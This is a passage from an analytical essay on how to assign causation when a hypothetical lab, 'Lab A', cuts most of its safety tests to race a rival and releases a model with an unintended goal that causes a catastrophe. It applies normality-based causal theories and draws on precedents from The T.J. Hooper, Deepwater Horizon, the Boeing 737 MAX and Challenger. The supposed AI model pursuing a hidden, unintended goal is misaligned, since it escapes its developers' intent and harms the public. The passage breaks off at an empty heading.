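These arguments are mostly about prudence. The moral objection is simpler, which is that Lab A would have received most of the benefit of releasing first, while the public bore most of the risk and had no say in the decision. That objection holds whether or not anyone had written a rule about testing.

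### If a less careful rival would otherwise lead

The best argument for racing is also about safety. In its policy, Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If a careful developer pauses while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. This could leave the world less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

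If this is right, a lab that always finishes its tests may make a catastrophe more likely, and racing could be a duty rather than merely excusable. The argument is strongest when the rival is known to be reckless, the first release gives its maker lasting influence, and the careful lab loses only a little safety by hurrying. It doesn't depend on the lab being greedy or on safety being unimportant.

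Lab A's case doesn't clearly meet any of these conditions. A rival that is about to release may have finished its tests. Lab A also gave up three-quarters of its own testing, and so lost much of what might have made it more careful than its rival. To justify the release, it would have had to show that releasing its rushed model was less dangerous than letting the rival release first, and the cancelled tests were its main way of finding out.

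A version of the argument applies to countries. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recommended in 2024 that the United States build a healthy lead, so that it could use part of it for safety work when the most dangerous work began. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes the leading country will want to use its lead that way, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment. Lab A faced a similar choice on a smaller scale, and gave up safety work to protect its position.

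Suppose, though, that the rival really was reckless and that this morally justified Lab A's racing. Lab A could still have broken a law or a promise. An ambulance driver who goes through a red light for a good reason has still broken the law, unless it makes an exception for ambulances. A successful moral defence of racing would therefore remove only the moral norm against it in this case.

### What developers say they ought to do

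Developers' public statements in late 2026 mostly support finishing safety work before moving on. Amodei called for a slowdown in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic and several other leading companies also signed an agreement with President Trump to police themselves. In November OpenAI wrote that it was "pacing" its models and would hold them back when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. By that norm, Lab A should have waited unless it thought three weeks of tests were enough.

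*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on how carefully its developers train it and partly on whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei thus makes developers responsible for preventing both misalignment and hasty release. According to Mathur, Amodei wants laws that would require companies to assess alignment before they train new frontier models or use them internally, and would let regulators block releases that posed unacceptable risks.

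A company can say such things without giving anything up, and it may favour rules that would slow its competitors. Anthropic's actions are better evidence because they slow its own work. Scripps News reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models, and that Amodei described the delays as costly. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Like a twelve-week testing rule, this sets a fixed minimum period, but the period is much shorter and applies to research inside the company. The self-policing agreement is weaker evidence that the signatories feel bound, because each of them judges its own conduct.

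### Whether a norm survives when most firms break it

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's *The Grammar of Society* (2006) distinguishes two kinds of expectation. The distinction offers a way to judge whether a norm exists when most developers say they should finish their tests but most do not. An empirical expectation is a belief about what other people do, for example that rival labs finish their tests. A normative expectation is a belief about what other people think one ought to do, for example that rival labs think everyone should finish their tests.

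On Bicchieri's account, a social norm exists in a group if enough members know the rule and would prefer to follow it provided that they expect others to follow it and believe others think they should. The group follows the norm only if enough members have both expectations. A norm can therefore exist without being followed, since people who would obey it if others did may find that others do not. Moral rules are different, because someone who accepts a moral rule has a reason to obey it whatever others do.

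Anthropic's old commitment resembled a moral rule, since it applied regardless of what other developers did. Its new promise to match careful competitors has the form of Bicchieri's social norm, because Anthropic will follow it if the others do. Kaplan's remark about competitors blazing ahead expresses the same condition. If other developers have similar preferences, an industry-wide norm of finishing safety tests could exist even while every company broke it, and better evidence about rivals' testing might be enough to make them all comply.

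*Do the right thing* (Bicchieri and Erte Xiao, 2009) suggests why public statements may not be enough. Participants in its experiment divided money between themselves and a stranger after learning what earlier participants had done, what those participants thought people ought to do, or both. When the two conflicted, participants' choices were predicted by their beliefs about what others did, but not by their beliefs about what others approved of. Labs that expect their rivals to race may likewise keep racing, however many declarations they sign. But the result may not carry over to labs, because the participants were individuals dividing small sums, while a company deciding on a release has lawyers, investors and regulators to consider.

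Bicchieri's distinction matters only for norms that depend on shared expectations. California's Act would bind Lab A even if every developer ignored it, and a promise to the public would bind Lab A even if its rivals broke theirs. The philosophy department's rule against professors taking pens likewise bound each professor whether or not the others followed it.

We can judge whether the unwritten norm still holds by how developers behave when one of them breaks it. If they hide or make excuses for cutting tests, they probably expect disapproval, and the norm is still in force. Anthropic's admission that it was three days late suggests that at least one company took its own rule seriously in 2024. The clearest sign that the norm had lapsed would be a lab openly announcing that it had cut safety tests to beat a rival, and nobody in the industry objecting.

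## Working out the verdict under different assumptions about what is normal

Hitchcock and Knobe proposed that people name the more abnormal of two necessary factors as the cause, and other researchers have turned this idea into formulas. Once we have decided how normal racing and misalignment each are, the formulas largely agree on which one counts as the cause, but deciding how normal they are is harder.

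### A measure of causal strength

In *Normality and actual causal strength*, Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017) proposed a measure of how strongly people regard a factor as a cause. Like Hitchcock and Knobe's theory, it assumes that people imagine other versions of what happened, and that they imagine a factor as present more often the more normal it seems. When they imagine it absent, they keep the other factors as they actually were and check whether its absence would have prevented the outcome. When they imagine it present, they let the other factors vary and check whether the outcome still happens. The factor's causal strength is the share of these checks it passes.

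Let n(R) be the normality of racing and n(M) the normality of misalignment, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that n(R) is 0.9 and n(M) is 0.1, and that someone imagines 100 versions of Lab A's release. In 10 of them, Lab A finishes its tests, finds the goal and prevents the catastrophe, so racing passes all 10 checks. Lab A races in the other 90, but the model is misaligned and causes the catastrophe in only 9 of these, so racing passes 9 more checks. Racing passes 19 of the 100 checks in total, so its strength is 0.19.

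For misalignment, 90 of the 100 versions contain a model with the goals its developers intended, and no catastrophe follows. The other 10 contain a misaligned model, and Lab A races in 9 of them. Misalignment therefore passes 90 + 9 = 99 of the 100 checks, so its strength is 0.99.

Racing fails a check only when Lab A races and the model turns out to be fine, which happens in n(R) × (1 − n(M)) of the versions. The same reasoning applies to misalignment, so the general formulas are:

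Strength of racing = 1 − n(R)(1 − n(M))

Strength of misalignment = 1 − n(M)(1 − n(R))

If we multiply these out, both contain the term n(R)n(M), which cancels when we subtract one from the other:

Strength of racing − strength of misalignment = n(M) − n(R)

The less normal factor therefore always has the greater strength, and its lead is exactly the difference in normality.

A rule may affect how often people imagine something. Icard and Knobe (2016), in *Causality, Normality, and Sampling Propensity*, give the example of police who deny a suspect his rights. Someone who believes that the police almost never respect those rights may still imagine them doing so, because that is what the police should have done. Similarly, people may readily imagine Lab A finishing its tests even if they think that labs hardly ever do, in which case n(R) is low although racing is common. Icard and colleagues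 did not test whether people go through such a process, and they point out that the formula would work with any other measure of normality.

### Three sets of assumptions

Nobody has measured n(R) or n(M), so the numbers in this table are only illustrations:

| Assumptions | n(R) | n(M) | Strength of racing | Strength of misalignment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Racing is usual and accepted, and misalignment is rare | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.99 |
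| Racing breaks a serious norm, and misalignment is just as abnormal | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Racing breaks a serious norm, and people half expect misalignment | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.46 |

If Lab A's critics start from the assumptions in the top row and then prove that Lab A broke a serious safety rule, the strength of racing rises from 0.19 to 0.91, which only equals the strength of misalignment. A breach of safety norms makes racing the cause only if the breach is more abnormal than the model's malfunction. The critics could try to show that this breach was exceptionally bad, or argue that developers should have expected some models to have dangerous goals. The bottom row represents the second argument, which is close to the view of the regulator who expects misalignment as an aid agency expects droughts.

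The proof that Lab A broke a rule also lowers the strength of misalignment, from 0.99 to 0.91, although nobody has learned anything new about the model. The more normal a factor is, the more strength it loses when the other factor becomes less normal. If n(R) is 0.9, lowering n(M) from 0.9 to 0.1 cuts the strength of racing from 0.91 to 0.19. If n(R) is 0.1, the same change cuts it only from 0.99 to 0.91. A very abnormal malfunction can therefore make racing seem much less of a cause when people think racing is normal, but has little effect when they regard racing as a serious breach. *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment* (Gill, Kominsky and colleagues, 2022) found the interaction that the measure predicts, both for moral norms and for norms of proper functioning.

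The strengths add up to 1.18 in the top row and 1.82 in the middle one, so they are not shares of responsibility, and a court could not use them to divide damages. A factor can also score high without being abnormal. If racing and misalignment were both ordinary, with a normality of 0.9 each, both would again score 0.91. The measure is more useful for comparing two factors in the same case than for deciding whether either should be called a cause.

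The ranking doesn't depend much on the choice of formula. One older measure is how much a factor raises the probability of the outcome. Racing raises the probability of a catastrophe from 0 to n(M), because a rushed release is harmful only if the model is misaligned, and misalignment raises it from 0 to n(R). The difference between the two increases is again n(M) − n(R), so the ranking in each row of the table stays the same. Icard and colleagues reject this measure as a description of how people judge causes, because it makes racing's causal strength independent of how normal racing is.

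### Combining frequency with acceptability

So far n(R) has been a single number, although racing may be very common and also very wrong. Icard and colleagues assume that people combine the two kinds of normality but do not explain how. A simple way to explore the problem is a weighted average, which is a device for the worked case and not part of anyone's theory:

n = w × frequency + (1 − w) × acceptability

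Frequency is the share of comparable releases in which the factor is present. Acceptability runs from 0, for something that flatly violates a prescriptive norm, to 1, for something that violates none. The weight w is the importance we give to frequency.

Suppose that labs race in 90% of releases and that racing has an acceptability of 0.05. Suppose also that misalignment has a frequency of 0.3 and an acceptability of 0.3. Then:

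n(R) = 0.9w + 0.05(1 − w) = 0.05 + 0.85w

n(M) = 0.3w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.3

Racing comes out as the cause if 0.05 + 0.85w is less than 0.3, so w must be below 0.25/0.85, or about 0.29. At w = 0.2, racing scores 0.85 and misalignment 0.77, but at w = 0.5, racing scores 0.67 and misalignment 0.84. Someone who weights frequency and acceptability equally would therefore call misalignment the cause, even if they consider racing almost intolerable.

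The cut-off of 0.29 moves a good deal if we change one assumption at a time:

| Change | Racing comes out as the cause if w is below |
|---|---:|
| No change | 0.29 |
| Labs race in 50% of releases, not 90% | 0.56 |
| Misalignment occurs in 1% of releases, not 30% | 0.22 |
| Misalignment has an acceptability of 0.9, because it is not a malfunction | 0.59 |
| Misalignment has an acceptability of 0.05, the same as racing | 0 (never) |

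The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle whether labs race in half of releases or in nine-tenths of them, but with equal weights that difference changes the verdict. The last two rows show that the verdict also depends heavily on whether an unintended goal counts as a malfunction. If it doesn't, racing is much more likely to be judged the cause. If an unintended goal is as unacceptable as cutting the tests and less common than racing, no weighting makes racing the stronger cause.

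These cut-offs are less precise than they look. We could count frequency, but acceptability has no natural unit. Two people who disapprove of racing equally strongly might rate its acceptability at 0.05 and 0.15, which would give them cut-offs of 0.29 and 0.20. A weight therefore means little unless we know how the person using it measures acceptability.

An average also lets a high frequency make up for a serious breach, which may be a mistake. Icard and colleagues describe an event as abnormal to the extent that it violates either kind of norm. One way to quantify this is to set an event's normality to its frequency or its acceptability, whichever is lower. Racing then has a normality of 0.05 and misalignment 0.3, so racing is the cause, and we don't need to choose a weight. But if only 1% of models are misaligned, misalignment has a normality of 0.01 and becomes the cause. Under this rule,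 Lab A could not defend itself by showing that every other lab races, but it could by showing that the model's goal was extremely rare.

### Ranking possible worlds

Halpern and Hitchcock (2015), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, do without numbers. They compare "worlds", where a world is a complete list of which factors in the model are present and which are absent. Three of these matter in the worked case:

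| World | Racing | Misalignment | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lab A finishes its tests | No | Yes | No |
| The model has the intended goals | Yes | No | No |

A factor counts as a cause only if some world at least as normal as the actual one shows that the outcome depends on it. Halpern and Hitchcock call such a world a witness. The middle row of the table is the witness for racing, and the bottom row is the witness for misalignment. If both factors qualify, the one with the more normal witness is the better cause. In the pen story, the professor is the better cause because a world in which he leaves the pens alone is more normal than one in which the assistant does.

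We rank two worlds by comparing them factor by factor. One world is more normal than another if it is more typical on at least one factor and less typical on none. If each world is more typical than the other on some factor, they are incomparable, unless there is a special reason to rank one above the other.

Suppose we treat racing as abnormal because it breaks a rule, and misalignment as abnormal because it is rare. Each witness removes one abnormal factor and adds none, so each is more normal than what actually happened, and both factors are causes. But the witness for racing still contains a misaligned model, which is rare, and the witness for misalignment still contains racing, which breaks a rule. If we can't say whether breaking a rule is more abnormal than being rare, the two witnesses are incomparable, and neither factor is the better cause.

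Incomparability is different from the tie at 0.91. If we learned that the goal was slightly rarer than we had thought, n(M) might fall from 0.10 to 0.09, and the verdict would favor misalignment. If the witnesses were incomparable, the same discovery would not help, because we would still have no way to weigh rarity against rule-breaking. The weight w sets how much each counts relative to the other, so the weighted average gives a verdict whenever the numbers differ.

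Being unable to rank the two norms can also affect whether racing counts as a cause at all. If racing is usual but forbidden, then finishing the tests is unusual but required. Someone who can't say which norm matters more can't say whether the world in which Lab A finishes its tests is at least as normal as what actually happened. On Halpern and Hitchcock's definition, racing would then not be a cause. If misalignment is both rare and a malfunction, it would be the only one of the two that is.

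The same feature of Halpern and Hitchcock's theory gives a sensible result in one of their own examples. An assassin decides not to poison a drink, and a bodyguard, not knowing this, puts an antidote in it. The victim survives, but most people would deny that the antidote saved him. He would die only in a world with poison and no antidote. That world contains an unusual poisoning but lacks the unusual antidote, so it is incomparable in normality with what happened, and the theory does not count the antidote as a cause.

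The result is much less convincing in Lab A's case, because doubt about how to weigh custom against a rule is a poor reason to clear the lab completely. An investigator could avoid this result by deciding that the rule outweighs the custom. Racing would then be a cause, but the investigator would still need a way to compare a broken rule with a malfunction before choosing between racing and misalignment.

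Halpern and Hitchcock regard this flexibility as an advantage. Lab A's lawyer and its regulator could accept the same equation and reach opposite verdicts because they rank the worlds differently, but each would have to give reasons for their ranking. In their companion paper, *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2012), Halpern and Hitchcock deliberately leave "normality" ambiguous because they suspect that the statistical and prescriptive senses affect causal judgements in roughly similar ways.

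### Keeping probabilities and norms apart

*Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (Beckers and Vennekens, 2015) responded to *Graded Causation and Defaults* before that paper was published. Beckers and Vennekens accept that both statistical and prescriptive normality influence causal judgements, but object to combining them in one ranking. In their system, a probability describes how often something happens and, where a norm applies, a second number describes how often it ought to happen. The second number does not affect predictions. It replaces the probability only when we ask what would happen if everyone followed the norm.

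For the pen story, they suppose that professors take pens with a probability of 0.7 and assistants with a probability of 0.8. The rule against professors taking pens has its own number, close to 0. When both factors are necessary, as they are here, a factor's strength is 1 minus the norm's number, or 1 minus the probability if there is no norm. The professor's strength is therefore close to 1 and the assistant's is 0.2. Without the rule, the professor's strength would be only 0.3.

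If we assign the norm against racing a value of 0.05, the same formula gives racing a strength of 0.95, whether 10% or 90% of labs race. If misalignment has a frequency of 0.3 and breaks no norm, its strength is 0.7, so racing counts as the cause. But if misalignment breaks a norm of proper functioning that allows it only 1% of the time, its strength is 0.99, so misalignment counts as the cause. If both norms are absolute, both factors have a strength of 1 and they tie.

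Beckers and Vennekens therefore don't need a weight for frequency. Instead, we have to decide whether misalignment breaks a norm and, if so, how strict that norm is compared with the one against racing. Their scores for misalignment and racing also differ by n(M) − n(R), if n now stands for the norm's number wherever there is a norm. So they disagree with Icard and colleagues mainly about what to put into the formula.

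Keeping the numbers separate is useful in practice, because a regulator needs the 90% to predict how many labs will race next year and the 0.05 to judge what Lab A did. An equally weighted average gives 0.475, which helps with neither. Keeping them separate also answers Stapleton's objection to Hart and Honoré, because a breach gets the same score no matter how many others commit it.

The drawback is that once a norm exists, how many people follow it can't matter. Hitchcock and Knobe thought that people often see conduct as less wrong when it is common. To allow for this, Beckers and Vennekens would have to make the norm less strict for common conduct, so that frequency could affect the verdict indirectly.

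Beckers and Vennekens also object that Halpern and Hitchcock never count a typical event as a cause. Suppose that you win a car if a ten-sided die lands below 7. If it doesn't, you get 100 more throws, and you win only if every one of them lands above 1. Your first throw is a 1 and you get the car. That throw obviously caused you to win, but Halpern and Hitchcock's theory doesn't count it as a cause because it had a 60% chance of succeeding. Beckers and Vennekens give it a strength of 0.4. If racing is usual, with a frequency of 90%, and no norm forbids it, they would give Lab A's racing a strength of 0.1, making it a minor cause, while Halpern and Hitchcock would not count it as a cause at all.

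### If the case has a different structure

All these results assume that the catastrophe needed both factors. If racing alone or misalignment alone would have been enough, the measure from Icard and colleagues sets each factor's causal strength equal to its own normality, so the more normal factor counts as the stronger cause. In their experiments, people did regard someone who broke a norm as less of a cause in such cases. An investigator therefore has to establish that both factors were necessary before arguing about which was more abnormal.

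The verdict can also change if the full tests might have missed the goal. In the earlier table, the assumptions most favourable to racing set n(R) at 0.1 and n(M) at 0.6. If the twelve weeks of tests had only a 50% chance of finding the goal, then in a natural extension of the measure the strength of racing falls from 0.96 to 0.51, because finishing the tests would have prevented the catastrophe only half the time. The strength of misalignment rises from 0.46 to 0.73, because misalignment can now lead to a catastrophe without racing. With these values of n(R) and n(M), racing comes out as the cause only if the tests had at least about a 65% chance of finding the goal. Proof that Lab A broke a serious rule would therefore not be enough to identify racing as the cause without evidence that the missing tests would probably have found the goal.

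A more basic problem arises if racing also makes misalignment more likely, which the worked case rules out. Icard and colleagues derived their measure only for two causes with no link between them, and left other structures to later research. The derivation used the same n(M) whether or not the lab raced, but if racing makes misalignment more likely, n(M) changes when we imagine that the lab didn't race.

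For example, suppose that labs race in half of all releases, and that 80% of models are misaligned when they do but only 10% when they don't. The overall frequency of misalignment is then 45%. If we ignore acceptability and extend the measure in the same way as before, the strengths are:

Racing = 1 − 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.90

Misalignment = 1 − 0.45 × (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.78

Racing counts as the cause even though it is slightly more common than misalignment, so the rule that the less normal factor is always the cause no longer holds. Racing is favored because it brings with it many of the conditions required for the catastrophe.

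A causal link between racing and misalignment can also remove the deadlock in Halpern and Hitchcock's theory. If Lab A's haste produced the misaligned goal, then without racing there would have been no misalignment either. The witness for racing becomes a world in which the lab finishes its work, the model is sound and there is no catastrophe. This world is more normal than the witness for misalignment, in which the lab races but the model happens to be sound, so racing is the better cause. We don't have to decide whether a broken rule is less normal than a malfunction, because the witness for racing now contains neither.

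Misalignment would still be the more immediate cause, and it is less clear how people choose between an immediate cause and an earlier one that made it more likely. *Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) tested several models of causal judgement on a realistic situation with both kinds of cause, in which causes made their effects more likely but did not guarantee them. A new model, the Exogenous Sampler, did as well as the leading ones, but all the models shared a failing. The figures of 0.90 and 0.78 are therefore best read as showing that the simple rule can fail, not as a prediction of what people would say about a lab whose haste had led to a misaligned AI.

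## How courts and accident inquiries treat a dangerous practice that is common

Courts and accident inquiries have often had to judge dangerous practices that were common in an industry, and they have seldom found a practice acceptable just because it was common. But they can treat the same practice quite differently, because a court has to decide whether a particular party did what it should have done, while an inquiry is mainly meant to prevent the next accident.

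### The tugs without radios

The leading American case on industry custom, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), has nearly the same structure as the worked case. In March 1928 the tugs Hooper and Montrose were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when each lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey. Both barges leaked and their pumps failed. The tugs had no working radios, so their masters missed an evening forecast of worsening weather. Four other tows had already taken shelter after a milder forecast that morning.

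Judge Learned Hand, writing for a federal appeals court, found that sound barges would probably have survived the gale, and that prudent masters who had heard the evening forecast would have taken shelter. The losses therefore depended on both the defects in the barges and the lack of radios on the tugs. The defective barges resemble Lab A's model, and the missing radios resemble the nine missing weeks of tests, because each would have given warning in time.

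The court upheld a ruling that made each tug and its barge jointly liable to the cargo owners and made each tug pay half the damages for the loss of its barge, so it did not choose between the two.

The tugs' owner could point out that only one company in the trade supplied radios. The sets on these two tugs belonged to the masters and were "partly a toy". Hand replied that reasonable care is usually what people commonly do, but that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt a new device. Some precautions are so important, he wrote, that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

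This remark went further than the case required. Hand found no custom about radios, since some tugs had them and some did not, and he thought a court could at least say that the careful owners were right. Lab A would be in the same position as the tugs if even a few developers reliably finished their tests. If every developer cut their tests, a court would need Hand's broader principle.

### The rule on custom today

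Later courts have accepted that, in American negligence law, following an industry's custom is evidence of reasonable care but not a complete defence. The legal database Go Syfert lists decisions citing Hand's opinion as recently as 2023, when a federal court in Wisconsin observed that industry norms may not reflect reasonable prudence.

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1903 that "what usually is done may be evidence of what ought to be done", but that the duty depends on what a reasonably prudent person would do, even if most people do less. The Washington Supreme Court quoted this passage in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). For Holmes, a statistical norm was evidence of what the prescriptive norm required but could not replace it.

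*Helling* applied this to doctors, whom courts have traditionally allowed to set their own standard of care. Eye specialists did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, but the court still held the defendants negligent because the test was simple, fairly cheap and normally harmless. Hand had also noted that an adequate radio for a tug cost little. Nine weeks of testing could cost an AI lab far more, so Lab A could argue that these precedents concern much easier precautions.

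Hand later offered a way to take the cost into account. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), another case about a barge, he suggested that a precaution is required if its burden B is less than the probability of the harm P multiplied by the size of the loss L:

B < P × L

Suppose that nine more weeks of tests would have cost Lab A $2 billion and that the catastrophe did $100 billion of damage. Lab A should have run the tests if they would have reduced the probability of catastrophe by more than 2 percentage points. The number of other labs that cut their tests is not part of this calculation. It could still matter as evidence, for example if other labs had good reason to think that long tests found very little.

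All this concerns breach of duty. Hand treated causation as a separate question, asking what would have happened if the tugs had carried working radios. If the evening forecast had been for fair weather, the tugs would have been just as badly equipped, but the lack of radios would not have caused the loss. A court that found Lab A negligent would still have to ask whether the missing tests would have detected the goal.

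We therefore can't use the rule on custom to decide whether racing or misalignment was "the cause". But when courts decide what should have happened, they don't let an industry lower the standard merely by failing to meet it. This supports Stapleton's objection to treating a common breach as part of the normal course of events. Courts have a particular reason for the rule, however, since an industry that could set its own legal standard would have less reason to improve. Someone who only wants to explain an accident may not share that reason.

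### The Deepwater Horizon commission

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven men and began a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The cement at the bottom of the well had failed to keep oil and gas out. A national commission appointed by President Obama to investigate had to decide how much of the blame belonged to particular mistakes on the rig and how much to the industry's usual practices.

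The commission listed nine decisions by BP and its contractors Halliburton and Transocean that had increased the risk. According to Mother Jones' *BP Disaster was "Avoidable"* (2011), seven of the nine saved time, and less risky alternatives were available. The commission wrote that many of the decisions had saved the companies significant time and money "whether purposeful or not". It could therefore criticise the haste without establishing whether anyone had deliberately cut corners. An inquiry into Lab A could do the same, but it would need evidence about the rival before calling the lab's haste racing.

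The commission was clearer that the conduct was not exceptional. As Mother Jones reported, it denied that the blowout resulted from "aberrational decisions made by rogue industry or government officials". It called the root causes "systemic" and said a similar disaster might well happen again without reform of both industry practices and government policies. MPR News' *Panel: Gulf oil spill could happen again* (2011) gives an example of the government's part, reporting that regulators took 90 minutes to approve BP's request to set an unusually deep cement plug.

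Other oil companies had said that they would not have taken BP's risks. William Reilly, a co-chairman of the commission, was not persuaded, because Halliburton and Transocean, which worked for oil companies around the world, had also made serious mistakes. His inference was reasonable, but it did not rest on a count of how other companies drilled their wells, so it is better evidence that the same mistakes could happen elsewhere than that most companies were already making them.

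In its final report, which Rusch summarises, the commission traced the immediate causes of the blowout to a series of identifiable errors. It added, in a passage quoted by Network Rail, that these errors revealed such systematic failures in managing risk that they cast doubt on "the safety culture of the entire industry". The commission used "immediate causes" for the particular errors and "root causes" for the common practices behind them.

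This is almost the reverse of Hart and Honoré's test. They would treat an industry's usual practice as part of the background, but the commission emphasised it because it was usual and could lead to another blowout. An inquiry that reasoned this way about Lab A might name racing as a root cause because every lab raced, the same fact that Lab A's lawyers would use to dismiss racing as a cause. To be consistent, the inquiry would also have to call misalignment systemic if many other models had dangerous goals.

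In 2014 a federal judge, Carl Barbier, held that BP had been grossly negligent, and assigned 67% of the fault to BP, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton. Gross negligence means an extreme departure from the care required. The finding is compatible with the commission's denial that the decisions were aberrational, because the judge compared BP's conduct with what the company ought to have done, while the commission compared it with the practice of an industry it thought complacent. A 2015 ruling in the same litigation cites *The T.J. Hooper*.

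### Two reports on the Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing 189 people. Less than five months later, another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a sensor. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s and handled differently. It had developed the MAX to compete with the Airbus A320neo.

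Indonesia's accident investigators listed nine contributing factors in their October 2019 report on the Lion Air crash and did not call any of them the cause. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) quotes their definition of a contributing factor as anything whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. A factor doesn't have to be unusual or wrong to meet this definition. In the worked case, racing and misalignment would both qualify.

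Several of the nine factors concern the software. It relied on a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, so one faulty sensor could make it respond wrongly. According to HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*, the investigators also criticised how Boeing designed the software and how it was certified. Other factors were a badly calibrated replacement sensor, poor maintenance records and the crew's difficulty managing many alerts at once.

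One of the nine factors the investigators listed was Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond to a malfunction. They acknowledged that these assumptions were consistent with industry guidelines, but listed them because they had turned out to be wrong. The list does not include pressure to match Airbus.

Even when investigators decline to pick a cause, their readers may pick one. DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) named only design flaws in its headline, although the article also mentioned poorly trained pilots.

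In the United States, the House transportation committee spent eighteen months investigating both Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the aircraft's development. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the five themes of the committee's September 2020 report. The first is production pressures, and the second is Boeing's faulty assumptions about design and performance, including those about MCAS. The other three concern Boeing's concealment and its influence over the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft.

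The House Transportation Committee described "tremendous financial pressure" on Boeing to compete with Airbus's A320neo, in a passage reproduced in Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) says that this pressure led to extensive efforts to cut costs and keep to the schedule. Boeing's managers put countdown clocks in conference rooms, according to a congressman quoted in WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*.

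But the committee traced the crashes to several failures, and it treated competition as something that helped to produce them. Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*, quotes its statement that the crashes were "not the result of a singular failure". In the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the same passage attributes the crashes to faulty technical assumptions by engineers, a lack of transparency by managers and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA. The sentence listing these failures does not mention competition, which the committee discusses elsewhere.

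The committee also criticised the use of Boeing employees to do some of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. Plane & Pilot calls this arrangement nearly universal in manufacturing, but the committee thought it created conflicts of interest.

The two reports agree that the software was badly designed, and differ mainly in how far back they traced the causes. International rules make prevention the sole purpose of an accident investigation and exclude assigning blame, so the Indonesian investigators concentrated on the aircraft, its maintenance and its crew. The committee oversees the FAA and can propose laws, so it had more reason to examine incentives. Its report should be read with some caution because the Democratic majority's staff prepared it, but the evidence of commercial pressure is no less relevant.

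The House report is only a partial precedent for blaming racing in the worked case. If competition led Boeing to design MCAS badly, then competition helped create the technical fault, whereas Lab A's model already had its goal when the lab cut its tests. Boeing's approach to pilot training is a closer match. Boeing had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training, so it had a strong commercial reason to avoid a precaution that might have helped pilots deal with the fault.

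### How departures came to seem normal at NASA

The countdown clocks suggest that managers knew they were putting the schedule first. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a less deliberate process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because the rubber O-rings meant to seal it had failed. A presidential commission called the failure of the joint, which it traced to a faulty design, "the cause of the accident" and the flawed decision to launch "the contributing cause".

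Vaughan concluded that NASA's managers had mostly followed the safety rules, and that their idea of an acceptable risk had changed. Many people had assumed that the managers knowingly broke the rules to keep to their schedule.

Under the original design, hot gas was not supposed to damage the O-rings at all. When engineers found damage after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, they investigated, calculated that a ring could have lost considerably more material and still sealed the joint, and judged the risk acceptable. Damage recurred on later flights, and Vaughan describes the same sequence each time: a sign of danger, an official acknowledgement of the increased risk, a review of the evidence, an official decision to accept the risk, and another launch. In 1985, after gas had damaged a backup ring, NASA formally restricted launches but waived the restriction for each flight that followed.

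Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". Every decision to accept damage became a precedent for the next one. Each new problem looked small compared with the previous flight, although the total change from the original design was large. Hitchcock and Knobe suggested that people often take what is common to be acceptable. Engineers and managers at NASA reached that conclusion through formal reviews and supported it with calculations. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission, objected that earlier successful launches proved little, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette does not make the next one safe.

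Lab A could drift in the same way. Suppose it ran twelve weeks of tests for one model, nine for the next and six for the one after that, and nothing went wrong. It might then plan and run only three weeks of tests for its next release. By the definition used here, it would no longer be racing, because it would have finished all its planned tests. An investigator who compared the release only with its plan would find nothing abnormal and would miss that Lab A had cut its testing by three-quarters since the first release.

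Competition could still explain the drift even if nobody mentioned the rival when planning the last release. Vaughan thought pressure to launch did matter at NASA, but mainly through routines and assumptions that people had come to take for granted. An inquiry that looked only for a conscious decision to put speed before safety could miss this kind of pressure.

Not everyone at NASA and its contractors came to see the damage as normal. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster manufacturer Morton Thiokol, warned in a 1985 memo that the seals could cause a loss of life. The night before the launch, he and his colleagues argued against launching in the cold, but their managers overruled them after NASA challenged their evidence. An official decision to accept a risk is therefore weak evidence that the people who best understood the risk accepted it.

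### The Hugging Face incident

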